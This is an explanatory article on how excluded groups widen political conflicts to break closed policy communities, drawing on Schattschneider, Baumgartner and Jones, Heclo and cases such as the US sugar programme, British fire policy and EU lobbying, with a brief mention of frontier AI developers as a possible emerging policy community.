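# Expanding the scope of conflict to break closed policy communities

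## What is a closed policy community, and how could outsiders open one?

Expanding the scope of conflict is a political strategy in which a group that keeps losing within a narrow circle of decision-makers brings in outsiders, hoping that a larger and different group will decide differently. The narrow circle is often a closed policy community, made up of a few officials, legislators, firms and experts who deal with one area of policy year after year, share basic assumptions about it and can keep other people out. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote the classic account of the strategy in 1960, and from the early 1990s Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones built a theory of policy change around it.

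Such circles need no conspiracy to form. They grow out of an ordinary shortage of attention.

### Why governments divide policy among specialists

A national government faces thousands of questions at any time, such as how much pesticide may remain on an apple or how much capital a bank must hold. No president or legislature can think about most of them. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, start from the work of Herbert Simon, who studied how people and organisations decide when they have too little time and knowledge to weigh everything. A person can give conscious attention to only one thing at a time, but an organisation can divide its work so that one office handles pesticides while another handles banks. This is called parallel processing. Serial processing means taking issues one after another, or a few at a time.

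Specialists in and around Congress and the federal agencies handle nearly all issues in American government in parallel, out of public view. A few issues reach the president and Congress as a whole, who take them one at a time while reporters and voters watch. Political scientists call decision-making at this level macropolitics. It can handle only a few issues at once, so an issue that gets attention there tends to crowd out another. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *The Politics of Attention*, add that policymakers seldom lack information. Interest groups, agencies, universities and think tanks bombard them with it, and the hard part is choosing what to take seriously. Whether policymakers act on a warning may therefore depend on how many other issues are competing for their attention.

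Salience usually means how much the general public attends to an issue. Fuel prices are highly salient, while the accounting treatment of fuel stocks has no salience. Most of what government does is closer to the accounting in how little public attention it gets.

Cairney, in *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), a chapter of his textbook on public policy, describes a closed policy community as an exchange between officials and specialist organisations. Officials need information, advice and help in carrying out policy, and the organisations provide these in return for influence. The exchange makes sense whichever party holds office, which is one reason so much policy stays the same after a change of government. The specialists still bargain and adjust policy as circumstances change, but the adjustments are small because nobody outside the community is pressing for larger ones.

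### What makes a community closed

The officials, legislators, firms, groups and experts who regularly deal with one policy area form a policy subsystem. In the United States, a subsystem typically includes one or two congressional committees, the agency that carries out the policy, and the organised interests it affects. Subsystems can be open or closed. Several interests may fight inside one for decades, or a single interest may dominate it. Scholars call a tight alliance of committee, agency and interest an iron triangle, and a loose, shifting group of people who know about a subject an issue network. Baumgartner and Jones use the term policy monopoly when one interest dominates a subsystem and has both its own institutions and a widely accepted idea to justify them.

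A closed policy community sits at the tight end of this range. Richardson, in *Government, Interest Groups and Policy Change* (2000), reports a definition that the British political scientist R. A. W. Rhodes used for years: stable relationships, a highly restricted membership that hardly changes, shared responsibility for delivering a service, and insulation from other networks and from the general public, Parliament included. Agreement matters as much as membership. The members may quarrel over a particular decision, but they see the same problem and accept the same range of answers. (The term is mainly British. American writers sometimes use "policy community" for something much more open, hence the word "closed" here.)

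Members of a closed policy community can keep outsiders out in several ways, some of which hardly look like exclusion. They can split a policy into parts too small for most outsiders to bother with. They can present it as dull, technical, or solved long ago and now needing only administration. They also settle disputes among themselves, because a member who takes a grievance to the newspapers draws in outsiders who may dilute every member's influence, including that member's own.

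British fire policy offers an example of a closed policy community. *Bringing Policy Communities Back In* (Grant 2005) traces a group that formed around the Home Office, the interior ministry, after a 1938 act required local authorities to provide fire brigades. The Home Office was already selective about whom it admitted. In 1921 it had refused Lloyd's, the London insurance market, a seat on a royal commission on fire brigades, saying that the commission could not hold everyone with an interest in fires. For more than sixty years, the group maintained a policy that put fighting fires ahead of preventing them and, in effect, put property, especially commercial property, ahead of lives. When Grant wrote, fires were killing over 600 people a year in Britain, about three-quarters of them in homes.

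Grant lists four conditions that help a closed community to form and survive, and the fire service met all of them:

- The public takes no sustained interest in the subject.
- People regard the decisions as technical, so that anyone who wants to join the debate must first acquire a good deal of specialist knowledge.
- The public is broadly satisfied with the service, which leaves ambitious politicians with nothing to campaign on.
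- The political parties are not fighting over whether the state or private firms should provide it.

People can be satisfied with a fire brigade without knowing much about its work. In brigade surveys, more than 90 per cent of people said they were satisfied, but one of Grant's informants remarked that nobody else could "stove in your door, flood the building and get a round of applause".

### The American institutions

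An excluded group in Britain in those years had few other places to take its issue, whereas there are many in the United States. A venue is an institution with authority to decide an issue, and venue shopping means taking an issue to the one that seems most likely to decide it in one's favor. Each venue has its own entry rules, language and regular participants.

Congress does most of its work in committees. Clause 1 of House Rule X assigns subjects to House committees, and bills on those subjects go to them. Senate Rule XXV divides up subjects in the Senate. *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* (2020), from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), separates this legislative jurisdiction from oversight jurisdiction, the power to review how existing laws and programmes are working, for instance by holding hearings and investigations. The boundaries between committees are open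 to dispute. On trade alone, according to the CRS's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes*, one House committee has "foreign commerce generally", another has "international economic policy" and a third has "reciprocal trade agreements". A group shut out by a friendly circle around one committee can take its issue to another with overlapping jurisdiction, whose chairman may be glad to hold a hearing.

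Regulatory agencies fill in the details that Congress leaves open. For example, a statute may require banks to be sound but leave an agency such as the Federal Reserve to decide how much capital that requires. The agency normally publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments, and then issues a final rule with the force of law. Anyone may comment, but responding to several hundred pages of draft regulation takes time and expertise, so the technical nature of the work helps keep outsiders out.

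Courts can strike down a rule if the agency exceeded its powers or skipped a required step, and they can hold a firm liable for harm. A trial judge also has to rule on a properly filed lawsuit, which matters a great deal to outsiders because a committee chairman can ignore their petition for years. But a plaintiff normally has to show a concrete injury, and the judge answers only the legal question in the case.

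State legislatures and attorneys general can act where Congress has not. Attorneys general, most of whom are elected, are the states' chief legal officers and can investigate companies and sue them on the state's behalf. One state's decision sometimes spreads to others. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, point to welfare reform, where the states moved first, and to tobacco, where Mississippi's attorney general promoted new legal theories that others copied. The tobacco settlement cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and removed its advertisements from billboards.

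Congress can also take decisions away from the states. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law overrides conflicting state law, which lawyers call preemption. Adkins and Pepper (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, distinguish express preemption, which Congress writes into the text of a statute, from implied preemption, which a court infers from the statute's structure and purpose. The usual grounds for that inference, according to *Preemption* by the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), are that nobody could obey both laws at once or that the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose. A federal agency can also displace state law if it stays within the authority Congress gave it, according to LegiSource's *Federal Law as Law of the Land*.

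The kind of preemption Congress chooses determines how much room states keep to set their own rules. A floor sets minimum requirements and, as a guide from Duke University (2022) explains, leaves stricter state laws in place. A ceiling forbids states to go further. An industry that is losing in several states therefore has good reason to ask Congress for a ceiling, which can undo all of its opponents' state victories in one vote.

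### The sequence from closed circle to new rules

The basic argument about how outsiders open a closed community runs as follows.

1. A small, settled circle runs a policy area while the public looks elsewhere.
2. A group loses inside the circle, or cannot get in.
3. It appeals to a wider audience: other legislators, reporters, a political party, the president, voters.
4. It describes the issue in a new way, so that these newcomers have a reason to care and feel entitled to an opinion.
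5. An institution that the circle does not control takes up the decision.
6. New institutions, or new rules for the old ones, give the former outsiders a share of the power.
7. Public attention moves on, and specialists go back to handling the issue in a changed subsystem.

The order of these steps is looser in practice than in a written account. Baumgartner and Jones call the public understanding of a policy, a mix of facts and feelings, its policy image. A new image and a new venue tend to reinforce each other. For example, a hearing before a committee new to the issue gives reporters a fresh story, and the story gives a second committee a reason to hold its own hearing.

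Road building in Britain went through part of the sequence. According to Richardson, the road lobby dominated the Department of Transport, where the people who made decisions on trunk roads saw new roads as the solution to a problem. But highway schemes also had to go through public inquiries, and in the 1970s environmental groups and local protesters used these inquiries to embarrass the department. They disrupted particular schemes and started a public argument about whether trunk roads were themselves the problem, without entering the core circle.

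Each step in opening a closed policy community can fail. Members who lose a dispute may not take it public, because they hope to win a later one or don't want to risk their place in the community. If they do go public, people may not care, or may be preoccupied with a war or a recession. Meanwhile, the other members will argue that the issue is too technical for non-experts, which is sometimes true. The people who do get involved may side with those members, or want something that neither side in the original dispute had in mind.

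Outsiders can find a sympathetic venue and still fail to change policy much. The committee that holds the hearing may lack the jurisdiction to report a bill, the judge may rule for the plaintiff on a narrow ground that changes little, and Congress may preempt the state law. Baumgartner and colleagues treat a place on the agenda of the president and the whole of Congress as a precondition for major change, not a guarantee of it, and observe that reform is often weakened at the point of decision. If a reform creates a new agency, that agency needs money, staff and defenders long after the reporters have left, and the people with the strongest reason to keep visiting it may be the ones it was set up to restrain.

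A closed policy community may be forming, or may already have formed, around frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, because almost nobody else can raise the money and computing power to train one. These companies also employ many of the people who understand the models best, so officials who want to write rules depend on them for information.

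## Why does the number of people in a fight change who wins it?

Schattschneider (1957) first made the argument in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He said that fairly small changes in these four features of a conflict can have large consequences. Intensity is how strongly people feel involved. Visibility is how well they can see what government is doing. For example, people who don't notice they are paying a tax seldom protest it, while opponents of public housing pressed for local referendums, which make a project hard to overlook. Direction is where the line between the sides runs, and moving the line can turn allies into opponents. Scope is how many people take part and who they are.

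Schattschneider offered this as a way of looking at politics and did not claim to have proved any of it. Later scholars had to turn it into claims that evidence could contradict.

He explained scope with three men. Tom and Dick are in a dispute when Harry comes along. Harry's arrival changes the dispute whatever he does next, and so does every later arrival. If Harry joins Tom, Dick faces two opponents. Even if Harry only watches, Tom and Dick both have to consider what he might do, and they may start arguing for his benefit instead of each other's.

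In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), Schattschneider wrote about a street fight and the crowd around it. Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, quotes him as saying that the audience "is never really neutral". He thought a growing crowd was extremely unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. Nobody can therefore predict the winner by comparing the strength of the original fighters.

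### An invented example

Suppose ten insiders decide a question by majority vote and split 7 to 3. Ninety spectators then demand a vote too. The table uses these made-up numbers to show the result for several kinds of audience.

| Who joins the ten insiders | Votes for the original winners | Votes for the original losers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 7 | 3 |
| 90 spectators, who split 36 to 54 | 43 | 57 |
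| 90 spectators, who split 54 to 36 | 61 | 39 |
| The same 36 who favour the winners, but only 27 of the 54 who favour the losers | 43 | 30 |

Widening a fight helps only the side that the audience favours. In the second row, the losers win without changing any insider's mind. In the third row, the spectators lean towards the original winners, and the losers are defeated by 22 votes instead of 4, even though their share of the votes rises from 30 to 39 per cent.

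The insiders' original lead also matters less as more people join. The losers start four votes behind, so they need a lead of more than four among the newcomers. If ten people enter, the losers need eight of them, or 80 per cent. If 90 enter, they need 48, or about 53 per cent. If 990 enter, they need 498, or just over 50 per cent.

In the last row, not everybody with an opinion acts on it. Most of the spectators sympathise with the losers, but half of those sympathisers stay at home, so the original winners keep their majority. Political audiences often behave like this, because a trade association with a permanent office in the capital can take part more easily than several thousand mildly annoyed people.

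### Keeping a dispute private, or making it public

People who expect to win in a small group try to keep the dispute there, a strategy Schattschneider called the privatization of conflict. They appeal to ideas such as free enterprise, privacy and local control. People who expect to lose try to bring in outsiders, which he called the socialization of conflict. They appeal to equality, justice or the equal protection of the laws because these give outsiders a reason to take an interest.

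A worker who argues alone with an employer about wages will usually lose, because the employer can replace the worker more easily than the worker can find another job. A union brings the other workers into the dispute, and a minimum-wage law brings in legislators and judges. According to Wikisum, Schattschneider thought the words "union" and "collective bargaining" implied an enormous widening of a conflict once regarded as a private matter between an employer and one worker.

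This is why Schattschneider expected losers to appeal to government. The winner of a private dispute already has what he wants and gains nothing by inviting the authorities to look at it. Schattschneider therefore saw lobbying as a sign that somebody had failed to keep a conflict private. An appeal is worthless if the authority has no power to act on it, and he thought this explained why people who want to keep conflicts private so often campaign for smaller and cheaper government.

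The level of government matters for the same reason. A dispute in a village of 1,000 people has 3,500 times as many potential participants once it reaches the government of a state with 3.5 million. Schattschneider saw merit in the separation of powers and two-chamber legislatures, which many people thought undemocratic. They slow decisions down, which gives losers time to find an audience.

### Who is in the audience, and what never reaches it

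Losers who get as far as a congressional committee have widened their dispute, but they mostly find other organised groups there. Pluralists, the political scientists Schattschneider was attacking, thought competition among such groups represented society reasonably well. He replied that "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent". Business associations dominated the groups that lobbied, and better-off people were more likely to join groups of any kind. He put more hope in political parties, because a party has to win elections and so needs support from people who belong to no lobby.

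Schattschneider (1960) also thought that organisation itself favours some conflicts over others, which he called the mobilization of bias. As he put it in the chapter *The Displacement of Conflicts*: "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out." Political institutions discriminate among conflicts much as the rules of football permit some kinds of violence and penalise others. A simple way to stop a conflict is to provide no place for it, or no agency with the power to act on it. In 1957, for instance, people in the big American metropolitan areas had plenty of complaints, but few institutions that covered a whole metropolitan area and could act on them.

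Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz developed this into a general argument about power in *Two Faces of Power* (1962). Researchers at the time often measured power by choosing important decisions and recording who got their way. Bachrach and Baratz objected that this method misses the power to keep a question from coming up for decision. They imagined a professor who resolves to attack a long-standing policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing, perhaps because he fears that colleagues will think him disloyal. The minutes would record no dispute and no winner. Political scientists call this a non-decision.

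Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) studies non-decisions by comparing Gary and East Chicago, two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed an ordinance against air pollution in 1949, but Gary did not pass one until 1962. One company, U.S. Steel, dominated Gary, whereas East Chicago had several large employers. Crenson concluded that U.S. Steel hardly needed to lobby, because people in Gary expected it to object and that was enough to hold the issue back.

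The comparison is clever, but it assumes that people in Gary wanted clean air as much as their neighbours did. If they cared more about jobs at the steelworks, the delay may have reflected their wishes, and two cities are too few to rule that out. More generally, most tests of Schattschneider's thesis study issues on which groups are already lobbying, so they leave out every issue that nobody managed to raise.

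### Takeover rules and executive pay

The best-known modern version of the argument is that business power falls as political salience, or public attention to an issue, rises. Culpepper (2010) sums up the finding of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* this way in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*. He compared the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against the wishes of its managers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The four countries ended up with very different rules because their managers wanted different things. According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, Culpepper found that managers of large firms got the rules they favoured in all four countries, often against substantial political opposition.

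In Culpepper's account, managers won because few voters cared. Legislators and reporters deferred to the managers' expertise, and managers sat on the committees that drafted the rules. One such committee, the Peters Committee, was working on a voluntary code of good corporate governance for Dutch companies in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it, and its members came from listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange, with none from the unions. Dutch companies largely ignored its forty recommendations. Scholars of corporate finance treat the committee as a textbook failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that the managers kept what they most wanted, their defences against hostile takeovers.

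The four cases drew little public attention, so Culpepper turned to executive pay, which voters understand and resent, to see what happens when people do watch. Switzerland later provided a clear example. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, report that the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001 amid revelations about how much its managers had earned. Campaigners launched a popular initiative against "fat-cat salaries" in 2006 and gathered the 100,000 signatures it needed. It passed in March 2013 with 67.9 per cent of the vote, despite opposition from business.

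Culpepper has since extended the argument with Taeku Lee of Harvard in their book *Billionaire Backlash*. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, they argue that public anger after a corporate scandal can break powerful companies' hold on policy. Their cases include contaminated milk powder in France and Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026), an interview with both men, presents scandal as a way to mobilise the public even in a polarised country. However, famous scandals are likely to favour this argument, because scandals that were quickly forgotten are less likely to be included in a book.

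### When business is united

Smith found in *American Business and Political Power* (2000) that when American companies all lobby together, they lose in Congress unless the public is on their side. He studied lawmaking since the Second World War, using the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce to identify the issues on which business was united. These issues, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention, so voters learn enough about them to hold their representatives to account.

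Smith's result fits Schattschneider's argument well, but it covers only the issues that unite business. A single industry can seek an exemption from a rule without uniting business, and much of what companies ask for is like this. Baumgartner and Leech found that the top 5 per cent of issues drew more than 45 per cent of lobbying in Washington, while the bottom half drew less than 3 per cent. So a typical issue has only a handful of lobbyists, and they are mostly business firms.

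LSE (2014) reports that in the European Union (EU), business tends to prevail over groups with more diffuse interests, such as consumers, when its federations are united and the issue is highly technical. This seems to contradict Smith, but the technicality may explain the difference, because it keeps the wider public from getting involved. Companies from different member states are often divided over rules about how firms must make a product, as opposed to what the product must be like, and citizen groups do better on those rules.

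### Money and outcomes

If the size and leanings of the audience decide a fight, the original contestants' money should not predict the result well. The largest study of American lobbying supports this. Baumgartner and his colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington between 1999 and 2002. According to UNC Endeavors, they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, advocates and officials, examined 20,000 lobbying reports and identified 2,221 major players. The average corporation, trade organisation or professional association spent two million dollars a year on lobbying, about five times as much as the average citizen group. The researchers found no correlation between how much a side spent and whether it won. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the resulting book, reports that 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, and that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference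 between success and failure.

Alliances partly explain this, because a company that joins a fight may take the citizens' side. *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), an earlier paper from the project, found that individual businesses were much richer than individual citizen groups, but that the opposing sides on an issue were fairly even. Poorer citizen groups often worked alongside richer business and professional organisations, and contributed members and public legitimacy.

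Money can still do harm. The study also found a very strong bias towards existing policy, which includes whatever business won in earlier decades. According to a Cato Institute review, the study further found that money secures a place in Washington politics even if it doesn't secure victory, and that the issues of the poor are missing from the congressional agenda, a problem of the kind Bachrach and Baratz described.

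Lack of opposition does not help everyone equally, and outsiders may still need many supporters to win. Good Authority, a political science site, describes a lobbying effort for Army CH-47 helicopters that no group actively opposed and that won funding. Citizen groups that wanted changes to the criminal justice system also met no organised opposition, but they could not gather enough support to change much.

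### More groups, or more voters?

Political scientists often treat a wide conflict and a salient one as the same thing. Hanegraaff, Berkhout and Wonka, in *'If a Fight Starts, Watch the Crowd'*, separate them. They define scope more narrowly than Schattschneider did, as the number of organisations active on an issue, however little the public notices it. In Brussels, as in most places, far more business groups than citizen groups are ready to join a conflict, so business can bring in additional groups faster when they are needed.

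They tested this on a random set of EU issues and on records of interest groups' contacts with European Commission officials over time. In both, the business share of the groups taking part rose as more groups joined and fell as the issue became more salient. The rise with numbers is the opposite of what many readers of Schattschneider would expect, though it fits his remark about the upper-class accent. Their conference abstract does not give the size of either effect. Hanegraaff and Berkhout's *More business as usual?* (2019) examined seventy issues in the European Parliament, the Commission and the EU media. It found that who was represented differed little between these venues, while salience and scope seemed to matter more.

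Both papers measure who turns up, whereas *When and why does business lose* looks at who wins. It covers 70 laws that the Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, and the positions of more than a thousand companies, associations and other groups. Business did worse overall than citizen groups, but it could protect its interests where groups were not in conflict or where the European Parliament had a restricted role. So companies may turn up in large numbers on a contested issue and still lose, perhaps because they do so when they are already in trouble. The sample probably makes business look weaker than it is, since new laws are often proposed to change something that companies would prefer to leave alone.

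Citizen groups also seem to have more influence than business groups over which issues reach the EU's agenda, according to The Loop's *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*. Its evidence covers 56 issues and includes 37 interviews with Commission officials and 148 with interest representatives. Its explanation is that citizen groups can tell officials what the public wants, whereas business groups tend to offer only technical expertise. Part of the evidence is the groups' own view of their influence, which may be unreliable.

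Schattschneider's thesis therefore holds best when the newcomers are voters who follow the issue and lean towards the losing side, and less well when they are mostly other lobbyists. A campaigner who brings fifty organisations into a dispute that no newspaper covers may gain more opponents than allies.

### When business widens the fight

Companies can appeal to the public too. Morgan and Ibsen describe a Swiss proposal to raise inheritance tax and use the money to fund earlier retirement. Business leaders warned that investors would leave the country, and voters soundly rejected the proposal. The same voters had supported curbs on executive pay, which cost most people nothing. This time, the threat of lost investment gave ordinary voters a reason to side with the rich.

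German banks went further and used the losers' strategy themselves. They wanted looser EU rules on how much capital they had to hold, a subject that interests few people outside banking. They persuaded other companies and the trade unions that strict rules would leave small and medium-sized firms short of credit. Politicians could then publicly support what had been a bankers' complaint, and the EU loosened the requirements.

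Such warnings can also fail. In March 2014, only 13 per cent of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later, Britain held a referendum on its EU membership. The companies that campaigned to remain warned of heavy economic losses, but their opponents called this "Project Fear" and won the vote.

In Hungary, foreign manufacturers did better by staying out of public political fights. Viktor Orbán's government, in office from 2010, fought publicly over immigration and national culture, and it sponsored a new class of Hungarian business owners to satisfy nationalists. But it kept the policies that had attracted the foreign companies and continued to discuss investment and workers' skills with them in private.

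## How closed were American policy communities, and what replaced them?

In the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists and reporters also typically described American government as working through quiet understandings between officials and firms. The journalist Douglass Cater called these arrangements subgovernments in *Power in Washington* (1964), and scholars later called them iron triangles.

Each side of an iron triangle has something the other two need. The committee writes favourable laws and defends the agency's budget, and the agency runs the programme to suit the interest group, which gets subsidies or shelter from competitors. In return, the group lobbies for the agency and gives committee members campaign money and votes that help them win re-election. The agency also gets protection from meddling presidents. The three therefore have little reason to let anyone else in.

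### Sugar

Cater's best example was sugar. According to a May 1964 review in The New York Review of Books, he thought three parties normally controlled sugar policy: the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, the director of the Agriculture Department's Sugar Division, and industry representatives.

The programme they ran dated from 1934. Berman and Heineman explain how it worked in *Lobbying by Foreign Governments on the Sugar Act Amendments of 1962*. Each year the Secretary of Agriculture estimated how much sugar the country needed, and the government divided that amount into quotas for domestic and foreign suppliers. Restricting the supply usually kept the American price above the world price. Foreign suppliers could keep the difference, so a quota was worth a lot of money. The programme also protected domestic businesses from newcomers. According to the Minneapolis Fed, sales quotas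 effectively kept out new refiners, and acreage quotas did the same to new farmers.

Harold Cooley, a North Carolina Democrat, chaired the House committee. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a critic of the programme, quotes Cater's description of how Cooley received the foreign quota-seekers one by one, then called each back to hear his verdict. Cater thought Cooley had a zest for "this princely power".

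Cooley owed much of this power to procedure. The Constitution requires tax bills to start in the House, and sugar bills involved a tax. Cooley could therefore hold a bill back until the old law was about to lapse, leaving the Senate little time to change it. In 1962, the House passed its bill eleven days before the old law expired. Subcommittees screened bills on other crops, but the full committee handled sugar, so Cooley controlled it directly. Members who disliked his sugar bills hesitated to oppose him because he could retaliate against other bills they cared about.

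Foreign producers had no American votes to offer, so they hired lobbyists with connections. Berman and Heineman list President Truman's former Secretary of the Interior, who lobbied for Mexico, and a former congressman who lobbied for Fiji and told the committee how much he appreciated being back in the room. Some lobbyists' contracts paid them more if their client won a larger quota.

### Why so few people objected

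Consumers paid for all this, but most did not know it. Miller (1972), in *Analysis and Comparison of the Experiences Surrounding United States Sugar Legislation*, reports that by 1971 shoppers bought only about a quarter of the country's sugar directly. The rest reached them in soft drinks, biscuits and other manufactured food.

The cost to each person was also small. Americans consumed about 104 pounds of sugar each in 1970, so an extra cent a pound cost the average person about a dollar a year, hardly worth writing to a congressman about. Across some 205 million people, it came to more than $200 million, shared among a much smaller number of growers, processors and foreign suppliers. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why even well-informed consumers seldom organise in such cases. Those who campaign for cheaper sugar bear the cost of the campaign, but all consumers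 get the lower price whether or not they contributed.

Berman and Heineman found food manufacturers relatively passive about the high price of sugar, even though they bought far more of it than any household. Their competitors paid the same price, and almost all of them could pass it on to their customers.

### When outsiders did notice

Outsiders interfered with the sugar programme twice in the 1960s. The first time was over Cuba, which had supplied more than a third of American sugar in 1958. Meisler recounts in *The Politics of Sugar* that Cooley's committee voted 23 to 12 on 1 June 1960 to extend the programme without giving President Eisenhower any power over the quotas. But the quarrel with Fidel Castro's government had made sugar a question of foreign policy, and about a month later Congress gave Eisenhower the power to cut Cuba off, which he used at once. The vacant Cuban quota then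 set off an even bigger scramble among other countries, which still took their requests to Cooley's committee.

The second time, the lobbying itself caused a scandal. In 1965, according to Miller, Argentina was the only sugar supplier that did not hire a lobbyist, and the committee cut its proposed quota from 63,685 tons to 21,485. Venezuela, which had never sold sugar to the United States, hired a lobbyist for $50,000, and the committee raised its proposed quota from 2,676 tons to 30,809. These two cases don't prove that lobbyists determined the quotas, and the committee claimed to have used nine criteria, including the stability of a country's government. But it published the criteria only after opponents had attacked the quotas on the House floor.

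Newspapers denounced the bill, and senators complained that Cooley had given them no time to study it. The two chambers settled roughly halfway between their proposed quotas for both countries. The basic programme survived, little damaged by six years of intermittent bad publicity, and Congress renewed it quietly in 1971. Cooley had gone by then, but Price (1971), in *The Politics of Sugar*, saw more continuity than change. The new chairman thought much as Cooley had, and the groups involved had kept much the same interests and relative power.

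### Was sugar typical?

Earlier scholars had found similar alliances elsewhere. Arthur Maass's *Muddy Waters* (1951) described how the Army Corps of Engineers built dams and harbours in partnership with members of Congress and local interests, often with little regard for what the president wanted. J. Leiper Freeman's *The Political Process* (1955) examined how the Bureau of Indian Affairs, congressional committees and interested groups made policy on Native Americans.

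These cases show that closed circles existed but not how common they were, because a scholar looking for a cosy arrangement will naturally study dams or sugar. Cater himself thought that subgovernments differed. The New York Review of Books reports that he saw the defence subgovernment as "loosely knit" and so large that outsiders could occasionally discipline it. Oil companies got their way for almost the opposite reason to sugar growers. So many agencies regulated oil that the companies could exploit the confusion.

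### Heclo's issue networks

By the late 1970s, some scholars thought the iron triangle no longer described Washington policymaking well. Heclo (1978), in *Issue Networks and the Executive Establishment*, called the idea "not so much wrong as it is disastrously incomplete". Scholars had drawn it largely from early studies of agriculture, water and public works, where programmes benefited everyone in the alliance. Heclo pointed to newer disputes over abortion, consumer protection, energy and the redistribution of income, in which he could not tell who was in charge. The federal government had taken on many more tasks, and each one gave more people a reason to get involved.

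Heclo called the looser groupings around these questions issue networks. A grower belonged to the sugar triangle because he grew sugar, whereas people joined an issue network by following a problem closely, reading and talking about it, and trying to do something about it. A professor with no money at stake could belong if the White House asked for her opinion. Powerful interest groups belonged too, but many members cared more about being right than about material gain. Members shared information and knew one another's arguments, but they didn't necessarily agree.

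President Carter's energy plan shows how wider participation could make it harder to build support for a policy. Experts with close ties to conservationists drafted the plan and largely bypassed the economists, who then forced last-minute amendments. Once it reached Congress, tax reformers, nuclear power specialists and civil rights groups who wanted more jobs joined the argument. The administration had hoped for a united national effort, but no one could form a coalition from all these groups.

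Heclo saw some benefits in the change. Staff in Congress and the agencies now had a common language for discussing problems, even when they disagreed about the answers. A department head dealing with many groups could also look for new allies, whereas in a triangle the other two parties had already settled most questions.

He worried more about how any of these arguments would end. Voters need a few simple choices, but experts earn their reputations by finding complications and challenging accepted findings, and they can always do another study. Presidents also find activists harder to satisfy than sugar growers, who will accept money. Someone who believes a policy is wrong may refuse any compromise.

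He also worried about accountability. Presidents increasingly chose senior officials whom the networks respected, and these officials spent their working lives with other specialists. They were unelected and almost never had to listen to ordinary people. In Schattschneider's terms, the scope of conflict had grown, but mainly because more activists had joined.

Heclo supported this with a poll question about whether the people running the government knew what they were doing. In 1964, 28 per cent of Americans thought quite a few of them did not, and by 1976, 52 per cent did. Heclo acknowledged that many things contributed to the rise. Vietnam and Watergate happened in the same years, so the figures are weak evidence about issue networks in particular.

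### Counting the groups

Heclo offered examples but no measurements. Thomas Gais, Mark Peterson and Jack Walker provided survey evidence in *Interest Groups, Iron Triangles and Representative Institutions in American National Government* (1984). Many of the national associations surveyed in 1980 reported conflict in their fields. They argued that an iron triangle depends on agreement among the organised groups in a field, and that such agreement had become harder to maintain as citizen groups multiplied. However, one survey can't establish a trend, and older studies of sugar or dam policy are a poor baseline for federal policymaking as a whole.

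The most thorough study was *The Hollow Core* (1993), by John Heinz, Edward Laumann, Robert Nelson and Robert Salisbury. They studied agriculture, energy, health and labour policy, and interviewed people from more than 300 organisations, along with about 800 lobbyists and 300 government officials. They mapped the connections in each field by asking prominent lobbyists whom they knew and worked with.

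The researchers' map of connections between lobbyists looked something like a ring with an empty centre. Lobbyists mostly dealt with others who shared their interests, and in labour policy, unions and business were on opposite sides of the ring. If a small group had run a field, or a few brokers had arranged deals between the different sides, they should have appeared in the middle.

This is strong evidence that there wasn't one closed circle controlling each of these fields, but weaker evidence against closed circles in general, because the fields were so large. Agriculture includes wheat, milk, pesticides, food stamps and sugar, and a few growers could dominate one of these even if no single lobbyist dominated them all. Baumgartner and Leech found that most issues attract very few lobbyists.

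Heclo had expected something like this mixture. He thought issue networks lay on top of the old subgovernments and sometimes disrupted them, as when environmentalists took on the Army Corps of Engineers, but that it would be foolish to suppose they would simply replace them. Cairney, in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, adds that a policy community can exist inside an issue network, so a noisy public argument may hide where a few people make the decisions.

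### A scale from closed to open

In *Policy Networks in British Government* (1992), David Marsh and R. A. W. Rhodes offered a practical way to judge a particular case. They put the policy community at one end of a scale and the issue network at the other, and compared them on four dimensions. The table simplifies this scale and applies it to sugar in 1965.

| Dimension | Policy community | Issue network | Sugar in 1965 |
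|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Few members, who knowingly exclude others | Many members with a wide range of interests | Cooley's committee, the Agriculture Department and the industry; consumers largely absent |
| Integration | Frequent contact, stable membership, shared basic values | Irregular contact, changing access, constant conflict | Long-standing members who all wanted the programme, but who quarrelled over market shares |
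| Resources | Every member has something to trade, and leaders can commit their followers | Some members have little to trade, and leaders may not control their followers | Growers, refiners and committee members all had something to trade |
| Power | A rough balance, in which all members can gain | Unequal power, in which one side often gains at another's expense | Domestic producers could gain together; foreign suppliers competed for a fixed total |

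Sugar policy was made in a nearly closed community, though the fit isn't perfect. Miller reports that disputes over how to divide the market had split the industry so badly that no bill passed in 1964. In March 1965, fearing that Congress would otherwise write a law without them, the domestic producers and refiners agreed on a joint proposal and warned that it would collapse if anyone changed a single word. Foreign suppliers, by contrast, could gain only at one another's expense, because every version of the 1965 bill gave them the same total of 3.31 million tons.

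The four dimensions can change separately. A circle may admit new members who have nothing to trade, and so grow without sharing much power. It may also be closed on one question and open on another. Whether iron triangles run American government therefore has no single answer. Some policies were close to that model, others never were, and a policy can move toward it or away from it. Baumgartner and colleagues treat labels such as "iron triangle" and "issue network" as snapshots of a subsystem, which may be breaking up or becoming more independent when a scholar studies it.

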